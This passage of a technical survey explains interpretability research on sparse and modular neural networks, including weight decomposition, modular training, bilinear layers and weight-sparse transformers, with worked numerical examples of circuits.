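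*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automated more of this work. Its program groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the prompt and make the same answers more or less likely, then has language models describe each group. A description's score is the correlation between the group's measured behaviour and the behaviour another language model predicts from the description, with 1 being perfect. On the capitals task, descriptions by people and by language models did about equally well on what the groups respond to (0.78 and 0.77). Language models did better on how the groups affect the output (0.81 against 0.65), although a language model also made the predictions used for scoring. The program also found groups of neurons behind the harmful medical advice that one prompt got Llama to give. A person still has to set the number of groups.

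*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) suggests that the two approaches often find the same things. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 published transcoders for features whose incoming and outgoing weights both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest, but they were rare in early layers. The remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the original layer's computation less well.

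They also built an alternative to the transcoder by keeping only the most active neurons and training a small linear correction to the layer's output. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoder's were, even though it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. But neurons were much worse at detecting narrow concepts. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen to detect a phrase was really responding to it in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. A neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were more mixed. Elhage and colleagues had suspected this problem in their SoLU models, and using a small circuit of neurons doesn't remove it.

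### Decomposing the weights

A further option is to make the finished model's weights sparse instead of its activations. Several methods split the weights into simpler components, and some train a selector that picks the few components needed for each input. In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a version that needs no selector. It approximates a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices, chosen to give similar outputs on a sample of real activations $h$:

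$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\lVert hW-hAB\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The units are linear, so the original layer keeps its nonlinear function. The difference between $W$ and $AB$ remains unexplained.

Yan and colleagues replaced one feedforward matrix in GPT-2 Small and could then reproduce or disrupt the model's behaviour on four tasks using fewer connections than a transcoder needed at the same loss. Exact factorisations with dense matrices needed more connections, so factorising alone doesn't explain the result.

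Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the model. The errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90, but retraining the non-zero values reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used 21 million tokens of text and the sparse model 2.9 billion, but the first figure leaves out the text used to train GPT-2. About a third of the weights were non-zero in both models, so the comparison doesn't cover networks with almost all their weights at zero. Removing the decomposed model's circuits harmed its performance on all four tasks, while removing the sparse model's circuits barely harmed its performance on two of them. Yan and colleagues caution that their units can interact and need not each have a single meaning.

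## Modular wiring and bilinear layers, 2023 to 2025

A sparse copy of a finished model always leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. Researchers who wanted to avoid such copies went back to changing the network itself, and from 2023 some constrained its form without limiting the number of weights or activations. Modular training sorts the connections into groups that a person can study separately. Bilinear layers replace the usual nonlinear function with a multiplication, so a person can work out what a layer does from its weights alone.

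### Giving neurons a position

If two neurons in the same layer swap places along with their weights, an ordinary network's output stays the same, and so do L1 and L2 penalties. Training therefore does not favour placing neurons that work together near each other. In a brain, position matters because a long connection takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives artificial neurons positions too and penalises long connections.

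Each layer becomes a row of evenly spaced neurons. If $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the positions of two neurons in neighbouring rows, on a scale from 0 to 1, the connection between them has the length

$$d_{jk} = A\,|x_j - x_k| + y_*$$

where $y_*$ is the distance between rows and $A$ sets how much sideways distance counts. The penalty multiplies each weight's size by its length:

$$\text{total} = \text{loss} + \lambda \sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|$$

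Biases are penalised similarly, with $y_*$ as their length. If $A$ is zero, all connections are equally long and the penalty is ordinary L1.

A layer has two inputs and two neurons, with one of each at position 0 and one of each at position 1. With $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.5$, a straight connection has length 0.5 and a diagonal one 2.5. If each neuron is connected only to the input diagonally opposite, with a weight of 1, the length-weighted penalty is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Swapping the two neurons' positions makes both connections straight and reduces this penalty to 1. The L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases.

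Ordinary training would have trouble finding this improvement because it changes weights gradually. Halfway through the exchange, both neurons would have a weight of 0.5 from each input, so they would be identical and the network couldn't tell the inputs apart. Liu and colleagues therefore added a swapping step every 200 training steps. It picks the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer, tries exchanging each with every other neuron in the layer, and makes the exchange that lowers the penalty most, if any does.

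### Reading the drawings

Liu and colleagues wanted a network whose structure is visible in a drawing of its connections. One network with four inputs learned two formulas at once, $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$. It split into two separate parts, each connected only to the inputs its formula needs. Another network learned $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, and after training one of its layers had a single active neuron, whose activation closely followed the sum under the root. A third network separated two crescent-shaped groups of points with only six hidden neurons. The researchers could write it as a short formula, and removing any one of its weights caused mistakes.

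Liu and colleagues compared each network with one trained without the method:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Modular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared parts | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Formula with a square root | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Two crescents | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition with remainder | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
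| Combining rearrangements of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression by a small transformer | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

They describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for accuracy, but the loss rose about eightfold on one formula task and about elevenfold on another, from very low starting points.

The drawings showed a network's structure, but that structure could still be hard to interpret. The network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 ended up as a tree with three branches, which Liu and colleagues compared to voters in a majority decision. But removing any one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. If each branch could find the answer alone, losing one would do little harm, so the branches probably supply different parts of the evidence.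 Random changes of about a millionth in the starting weights also produced a visibly different, though still tree-like, network.

The network for rearrangements used nine active neurons to represent its inputs. One neuron behaved like a known mathematical quantity, with opposite signs for even and odd rearrangements. Mathematicians can represent the same rearrangements by three-by-three matrices, which have nine entries, but the neurons' values were not a simple recoding of those matrices. The best linear conversion that Liu and colleagues found left a relative squared error of 0.56.

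In the digit network, most of the weights in the middle layer were negative. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that the layer detects mismatches, so that a digit becomes more likely when certain patterns are missing. This resembles the pruned digit network of 2020, which seemed to recognise digits mostly by ruling out the others. Liu and colleagues ran all these experiments on a laptop processor in two hours or less, and left open whether the method works on larger problems.

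### Switching off one module at a time

A group of neurons that looks separate in a drawing of the network may not have a separate job. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested this on small networks that choose moves in simple games, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They kept the distances and the swapping but replaced each term of the penalty with a logarithm, roughly $\log(d\,|w| + 1)$. For connections of length 1, two weights of 1 add 1.39 to the penalty and a single weight of 2 adds 1.10, whereas under L1 either adds 2. The logarithm therefore favours fewer, larger weights. After training, they deleted the weakest weights and neurons and trained the network again without the penalty.

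The networks split into modules by direction of movement. For example, one module handled up and down, and another handled left and right. The table gives the drop in performance at the penalty strength where the modules first appeared. Return here is the share of games the network wins.

| Game | Fall in average return | Reduction in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among moving obstacles, flat grid | 11.4% | 90.5% |
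| The same in three dimensions | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Go to the correct one of two keys | 0.8% | 89% |

To check what a module did, Soligo and colleagues set all its parameters to −50, which effectively switches it off. In one key-game network, this cut up and down moves by 95%. In a three-dimensional network, switching off another module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. The modules were less cleanly separated under a weaker penalty, where switching off the left-right module cut left and right moves by only 42%. The researchers also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. Before any change, up and down moves in the key game led to 37 successes for each failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module switched off, and to 1 to 103 with its signs reversed. These results are stronger evidence than a drawing because the interventions confirmed a prediction about the network's behaviour.

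The same training exposed a flaw in a network that played the video game Pong. A drawing of the network showed strong connections from the input for the opponent's paddle position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the network had learned to rely on the paddle and would have been vulnerable to an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues removed that input and retrained the network, which then did only slightly worse.

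### Pushing weights into blocks

A simpler approach assigns neurons to groups in advance and penalises connections between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported that such training could make feedforward networks easier to divide, with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into $k$ groups, called clusters, and measured the share of squared weight that stays within them:

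$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \text{total} = \text{loss} - \lambda C$$

For example, suppose a matrix has weights of 3 and 2 within clusters and two weights of 1 between them. Then $C$ = (9 + 4)/(9 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.87. Halving the weights between clusters raises $C$ to 0.96. Halving every weight leaves $C$ at 0.87, so unlike L1, this penalty doesn't favour smaller weights overall. Because the penalty squares the weights, its gradient for a connection between clusters shrinks as the weight nears zero, so weak connections can remain.

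Random weights give a $C$ of about $1/k$. In a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a search for good clusters reached only 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 for random weights. The choice of clusters hardly mattered when the network was trained with the penalty, so Golechha and colleagues divided each layer into equal blocks. Two passes of further training raised $C$ in Pythia-70M, a small language model, from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters.

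The penalty made circuits smaller. Golechha and colleagues used a program to delete every connection that the CIFAR-10 network didn't need for a given class. On average, the circuits that remained in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters than those in the modular one. Removing the connections between clusters can't alone explain this difference, because Golechha and colleagues count only 1,024 of them among the network's 271,424 parameters. Four equal clusters in the 64-by-64 layer they describe would have 3,072 connections between them, but that is still only about 1% of the parameters.

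The clusters did not become more specialised, however. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. When the researchers trained the language model Gemma on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version had specialised clusters. For 80% of examples in a modular GPT-2, no cluster could give the right answer alone, so studying one cluster in isolation would explain little.

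An earlier version of this work was more optimistic. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported that clusters learned separate circuits for different classes. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, explaining that some interpretations had been incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well". The later paper concludes that the expected benefits for interpretability did not appear. It also concludes that overall performance didn't fall, although its own modular Gemma did worse than the ordinary one.

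Golechha and colleagues suspect that their clusters may be the wrong size for the tasks. A more basic reason to doubt that this penalty should produce specialists is that $C$ depends only on where the weights are, so a network can score perfectly while every cluster does part of every task. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) similarly found that another penalty based on the arrangement of neurons concentrated circuits in particular groups of neurons but didn't make individual neurons more likely to respond to a single class.

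Dividing a layer into blocks may also reduce what it can represent. Golechha and colleagues calculate that such a layer has room for exponentially fewer nearly perpendicular feature directions, if each feature stays within one block. Features would then be easier to search for, but under the superposition hypothesis a language model needs many such directions.

### Replacing the nonlinear function with a product

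Even a small, separate module contains nonlinear functions, and these make it hard to tell from the weights what the module computes. Bilinear layers avoid this problem. They are gated layers, which multiply two weighted sums together, but without the nonlinear function that Llama 3 and similar models apply to one of the sums:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad y = P\,g(x)$$

Here $P$ holds the outgoing weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of sums entry by entry. This multiplication is the layer's only nonlinear step.

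Lee Sharkey proposed in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, a group that included Sharkey, developed the idea in work published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, $w$ and $v$, and its activation is

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_i v_j\, x_i x_j$$

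This is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. An output of the layer adds up many neurons, so it is a weighted sum of the same products. Such an expression is called a quadratic form, and a single matrix $Q$ holds all its weights:

$$y = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, x_i x_j = x^{\top} Q\, x$$

Since $x_1x_2 = x_2x_1$, only the sum of $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$ affects the result. Replacing both with their average keeps that sum the same and makes the matrix symmetric, which simplifies the next step.

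### An eigendecomposition by hand

Take a layer with two inputs, two neurons and one output. Neuron A computes $(x_1 + 4x_2)\,x_1$, neuron B computes $x_2 \cdot x_2$, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. The output is

$$y = x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of $Q$ is a direction that $Q$ stretches or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the stretching factor. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the strength of a penalty.) The eigenvalues solve

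$$(1-\lambda)^2 - 2 \times 2 = 0$$

which gives $\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda = -1$. For $\lambda = 3$, the condition $Qv = 3v$ requires both entries of $v$ to be equal, so the eigenvector of length 1 is $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$. For $\lambda = -1$ it is $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The output is the sum of each eigenvalue times the squared match between the input and its eigenvector:

$$y = 3\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

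For the input (1, 2), neurons A and B give 9 + 4 = 13, and the eigenvectors give 13.5 − 0.5 = 13. The eigenvector version is much easier to read because it shows that the output rises with the size of the inputs' sum and falls with the size of their difference, which neither neuron shows on its own.

This description holds for every possible input, and finding it took no data. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn from sample activations and may fail on unusual inputs. The eigenvectors also don't interact, so a researcher can keep those with the largest eigenvalues and drop the rest. The resulting error is at most the largest dropped eigenvalue, ignoring its sign, times the squared length of the input. For the input (1, 2), dropping the second eigenvector above causes an error of 0.5, below the limit of 1 × (1 + 4) = 5. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could eventually support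 safety guarantees.

A drawback of the squares is that an input and its negative always give the same output. Adding biases to the two sums solves this by giving the layer linear terms. Pearce and colleagues mostly left the biases out because their models did equally well without them.

### Strokes, edges and a hidden target

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on networks with a single bilinear layer that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. For each class, they computed $Q$ from the weights and displayed its eigenvectors as images. A small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

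For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places, and the next two detect the bottom part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly respond to signs that the digit isn't a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothes, the eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Networks trained from different starting weights had similar leading eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

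These pictures also help trace single decisions. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network still answered correctly because the negative eigenvectors counted much less against 5 than against 6 and 8. The network mistook a 2 for a 7 because the 2's flat top and steep stroke matched the main eigenvector for 7 better than the eigenvectors for 2, which respond to more curved and slanted strokes.

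A harder test came from a public challenge in 2023 to discover the rule a network had learned. The network output "true" if a picture resembled either a particular image of a 1 or that image with black and white reversed. Others had solved the challenge using the training data, a hint and much ingenuity. Pearce and colleagues couldn't decompose the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. It had a single large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target image. Because the network squares the similarity between the picture and the eigenvector, one eigenvector covers both the image and its reverse. This network did need biases, because it had to learn a threshold.

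They also used the eigenvectors to compute, from the weights alone, patterns that make the network misclassify a digit when added to its image. These patterns lowered accuracy far more than scrambled versions did, so the eigenvectors therefore affect the network's answers.

### Noise and weight decay

Regularisation affected how readable the eigenvectors were. Without it, they concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the picture, a sign that the network had memorised chance details of the training data. Adding random noise to the training pictures gave cleaner eigenvectors that looked more like parts of digits. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had little effect.

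Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step, much like an L2 penalty. By contrast, it barely changed the leading eigenvectors but pushed many of the small eigenvalues to zero, which left fewer eigenvectors to examine. L2 penalties rarely produce zeros, but weight decay probably did here because a bilinear layer multiplies weights together. The smallest L2 penalty for two weights whose product is 1 comes from 1 × 1, whose squares sum to 2. For a product of 0.01, it comes from 0.1 × 0.1, whose squares sum to 0.02. The smallest penalty is proportional to the size of the product, so an L2 penalty on the separate weights acts like an L1 penalty on their product.

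Pearce and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. Their main text links more noise to a smaller number, but their detailed measurements show that noise increased the number and weight decay reduced it. An earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), reported that noise between the layers made eigenvectors easier to interpret. Pearce and colleagues saw no effect from noise inside the network, perhaps because their image models were so shallow.

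### Tracing "not good" in a language model

Unlike the outputs of a digit classifier, those of a layer in the middle of a language model have no obvious meanings, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to find features before and after the layer. They then used the layer's weights to calculate how pairs of input features combine to produce each output feature.

Their main example comes from a six-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. One output feature activates on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Its largest weights connect input features for negation with input features that favour negative words. Neither kind of input feature has much effect alone, so the layer roughly computes a logical AND of negation and negative sentiment.

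The eigenvalues of this feature's matrix show how a quadratic form can act as an "and". Two of them stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. The simplest case is the product of two inputs:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

If only one input is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. In the language model, the two leading eigenvectors reproduced the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the activation was large. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit by hand as a good example.

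They also checked many features in two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active, though a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variation. The layer's weights are exact, but the features used to interpret them come from an autoencoder, a separate network with its own errors, and the result depended heavily on it. Training one autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

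### What the bilinear form costs

Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models with three kinds of gated layer: bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU. ReGLU uses ReLU as its nonlinear function, and SwiGLU, found in Llama models, uses a smoother one.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
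| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss, but each step took longer, so the difference disappeared at equal training time. Faster code for any of the three could change that comparison.

Existing models can also be converted to use bilinear layers. SwiGLU multiplies one weighted sum by $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, where $z$ is a second weighted sum and $\beta$ is normally 1. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always one half, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of text, then trained it on another 280 million. Together, these were about 0.01% of the 3 trillion tokens used in the original training. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same extra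 training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. They did not test whether the converted model was easier to trace.

### Overlapping features and stacked layers

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, but the features of a network need not be. Suppose an output is the sum of the input's squared dot products with two overlapping features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors of its matrix point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of the features' sum and difference. Each eigenvector therefore mixes the two features, and someone who tried to name it would be naming a mixture. Pearce and colleagues accept that eigenvectors may have several meanings, and expect the problem to be worse when many eigenvalues are large.

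Stacking layers causes a more serious difficulty. One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs. A second layer multiplies pairs of the first layer's outputs, so its outputs depend on products of four inputs. Each further layer doubles the degree, and twelve layers give products of up to 4,096 inputs. With 512 inputs, each first-layer output is a weighted sum of 131,328 distinct pairwise products, and each second-layer output is a weighted sum of about 2.9 billion distinct products of four. A single symmetric matrix can't describe a second-layer output in terms of the original inputs, so the eigendecomposition that explains one layer can't explain the whole stack at once. In a transformer, attention and normalisation also come between the layers.

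A researcher can still decompose each layer separately and connect the results. *Weight-based Decomposition* did this for a deep network made only of bilinear layers and obtained a tree-like graph after removing the weaker interactions. In the language models, Pearce and colleagues decomposed one layer at a time and used autoencoders to find its input and output features.

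## Language models with almost all weights set to zero, 2025

Modular wiring and bilinear layers leave most of a network's weights in place, so a neuron in a language model still reads from the whole residual stream. In Arora and colleagues' circuits, a few hundred neurons can account for a behaviour, but about 100,000 connections run between the most important ones. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the number of connections by training small transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is non-zero. They found some circuits simple enough to draw in full, and presented the work at ICML in 2026.

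### Keeping only the largest weights

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, but they predict Python code instead of English. The training data was 35 billion tokens of code generated by larger OpenAI models, including 10 billion from deliberately simple and repetitive programs. In most of the models, eight layers read from and write to a vector called the residual stream, which has 2,048 positions, or channels.

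At each training step, the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights) updates every weight, and the method then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix can keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.90, −0.10, 0 and 0. If the update changes these to 0.90, −0.08, 0.09 and 0.01, the method keeps 0.90 and 0.09, so the third connection replaces the second. A removed connection can therefore return, unlike in Frankle and Bau's pruning, which removed connections permanently. But its weight starts each step at zero, so a single update has to make it larger, ignoring sign, than one of the weights that were kept. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores different sets of connections inefficiently.

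The number of non-zero weights falls linearly from fully dense to its final value over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Sparser models need larger training steps, so the method multiplies the step size by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. A model with a hundredth as many non-zero weights therefore takes steps ten times as large. Without this adjustment, reducing the number of non-zero weights gradually brought no benefit.

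The limit also applies to the biases and to the table that turns tokens into vectors. The exception is a dense table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it, which the model adds to its final scores. This table's entries are easy to interpret, and including it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. Activations are also mildly sparse, because a TopK rule keeps only the largest quarter of values by magnitude wherever a part of the network reads, computes or writes.

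Gao and colleagues also tried a soft penalty, using a smooth approximation to L0 that other researchers published in 2018. On a toy language task, models trained with this penalty had slightly higher loss than models trained with the hard limit at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties often switched off all of a model's weights, and the model stopped learning.

### Finding the circuit for a task

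To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name.

A circuit's edges are non-zero weights, and each of its nodes is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where some part of the network reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. The search for a circuit works as follows:

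1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node that is off outputs its average activation over the training data, whatever the input.
2. Tie each switch to an adjustable number between −1 and 1, which turns the node on when it is high enough. Training adjusts these numbers to lower the loss on the task plus a small charge for every node that is on.
3. Since a switch has no useful slope, use that of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place when working backwards.
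4. Find the smallest number of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, and count the edges that remain.

A loss of 0.15 means the circuit gives the correct token a probability of about 86%, since $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$. The switches stay the same for all prompts and token positions, so one circuit has to serve the whole task. The search depends heavily on its own settings, and the researchers ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. It found much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest estimated effects did.

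Gao and colleagues considered a seemingly stricter test, which replaces a node's activation with its value on a paired prompt instead of its average. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so this test would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments with this test, good scores were easy to get, but the researchers found the circuits unsatisfying when they looked at them.

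### Circuits a sixteenth of the size

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model that predicted code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges on average, using a geometric mean to limit the influence of a few very large circuits. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary mean of 505.

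Part of this difference arises because sparse matrices have fewer edges. If 20 neurons read from the same 20 channels, a dense matrix has 400 edges between them, while a matrix with a tenth of its weights non-zero has about 40. A person tracing the sparse circuit has fewer connections to follow, but not necessarily fewer neurons.

The researchers also ablated each circuit and left the rest of the model in place, which badly damaged performance on the task. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary by this test. They may still not describe how the full model works, and a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that they can mislead.

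The number of non-zero weights in the models ranged from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. Four changes to the training affected loss and circuit size differently:

| Change | Loss in predicting code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More weights set to zero, same total size | Higher | Smaller |
| Wider model, same number of non-zero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training text | Lower | Generally larger |
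| At least four non-zero weights for every neuron | Higher | Unclear |

Only the second change, enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed, improved both. Each doubling of the model's total size adds about one binary choice about where to put each non-zero weight. A wider model also gives each neuron fewer connections. With 10,000 non-zero weights, a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has ten per neuron on average, and a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 has five.

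A moderate amount of activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but models with too much did worse on both than other models. Weight sparsity also produced some activation sparsity on its own, as the values in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few large entries. Models with sparser weights could have more nodes active at once without the nodes becoming polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues had relied on activation sparsity alone, and these results suggest that sparse weights can have some of the same effects.

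A smaller circuit doesn't necessarily have simpler nodes. The researchers restricted each node in a circuit to two activation values and measured how much the loss rose. The results were noisy, but among models of the same total size, the loss generally rose less in those with more non-zero weights, although their circuits were larger. Some nodes that failed this test were still understandable. One has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

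### Two neurons that help close a string

The simplest circuit handles quotation marks. In Python, a string has to close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The model with this circuit has 118 million parameters, counting zeros. The team trained it with a slightly older version of the method, according to *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, OpenAI's notes for the released code.

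When the string opens, one channel of the residual stream signals a double quote and another signals a single quote. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer read these channels and write to two new ones. The first new channel is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes in general. The second is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes, so it records the type.

Two neurons are enough for this. Suppose, with simpler numbers than the model's own, that neuron A is active only on double quotes and neuron B only on single quotes:

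| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Detector (A + B) | Type (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double quote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Single quote | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer uses both new channels. It multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by a number from each earlier token (the key), then copies information (the value) mainly from the tokens with the highest products. The detector channel supplies the key and the type channel supplies the value. If the product is 6 for the opening quote and 0 for 20 other tokens, the quote receives $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or about 95%, of the attention. The head then passes on a positive number for a double quote or a negative one for a single quote, and this sign determines the closing mark.

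The type channel couldn't also supply the key. The query is positive, so a single quote, whose type value is negative, would score lower than an ordinary token, and the head would mostly ignore it. The feedforward layer solves this by representing where the quote is separately from which kind it is.

The query appears to be the same for every input. To check this, the researchers fixed it at one value for all the training data, which raised the loss about a sixth as much as setting it to zero did.

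The full circuit uses five residual channels, two neurons, one query, one key and one value. Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes because two of the residual channels appear twice, once where the feedforward layer writes to them and again where the attention head reads from them. Nine edges connect the nodes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that these edges can do the task alone and that the model fails without them. A reader can therefore follow every step of the decision, and the same nine edges apply to every string in the task.

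The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges in total, 32 of which are outside this circuit. Because there are so few edges, the researchers thought it might be possible to find such a circuit by reading the weights, without any examples of the task. This requires nodes and weights that have the same meaning everywhere. The channel that carries the head's output nearly meets this requirement, since across all the training data it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But the researchers picked it as a good example, and other nodes have several meanings. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be interpreted individually.

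### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

A second circuit, from a model with 475 million parameters, determines whether the model ends a row of numbers with `]` or `]]`. The double bracket is correct when the row sits inside another list.

The circuit has three stages. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head sums these into one signal that marks every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens and averages the signal over them. It writes this average to the residual stream as an estimate of how deeply the list is nested. A second head then acts as a threshold and makes `]]` more likely only if the estimate is high enough.

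An average is an unreliable way to count, because it also depends on how many tokens there are. The following invented cases, with a threshold of 0.15, show the problem:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]`, wrong |
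| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues tested for both predicted mistakes and found that the model made them. A comment containing an extra `[` led it to close a flat list with two brackets. As nested lists got longer, the unpruned model became less likely to close them correctly, in step with the depth channel's falling activation. This is stronger evidence than an ablation score because the researchers used the circuit to predict behaviour on inputs they hadn't used to find it.

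A later version of the paper adds that dense models of similar ability also make mistakes on long lists. Tracing the sparse model's circuit therefore exposed a weakness in ordinary models whose circuits nobody had traced. This doesn't prove that the dense models count brackets in the same way, since other mechanisms that dilute a signal over a long text could fail similarly.

The published diagram, with seven nodes and four edges, is simpler than what the pruning program found. The researchers removed 11 attention channels in a middle layer and 48 neurons in the last feedforward layer by hand, because these seemed to repeat or amplify existing signals, and rescaled two activations to compensate. Replacing the middle layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while removing the contribution altogether raised it by 0.004, so most but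 not all of the contribution was redundant.

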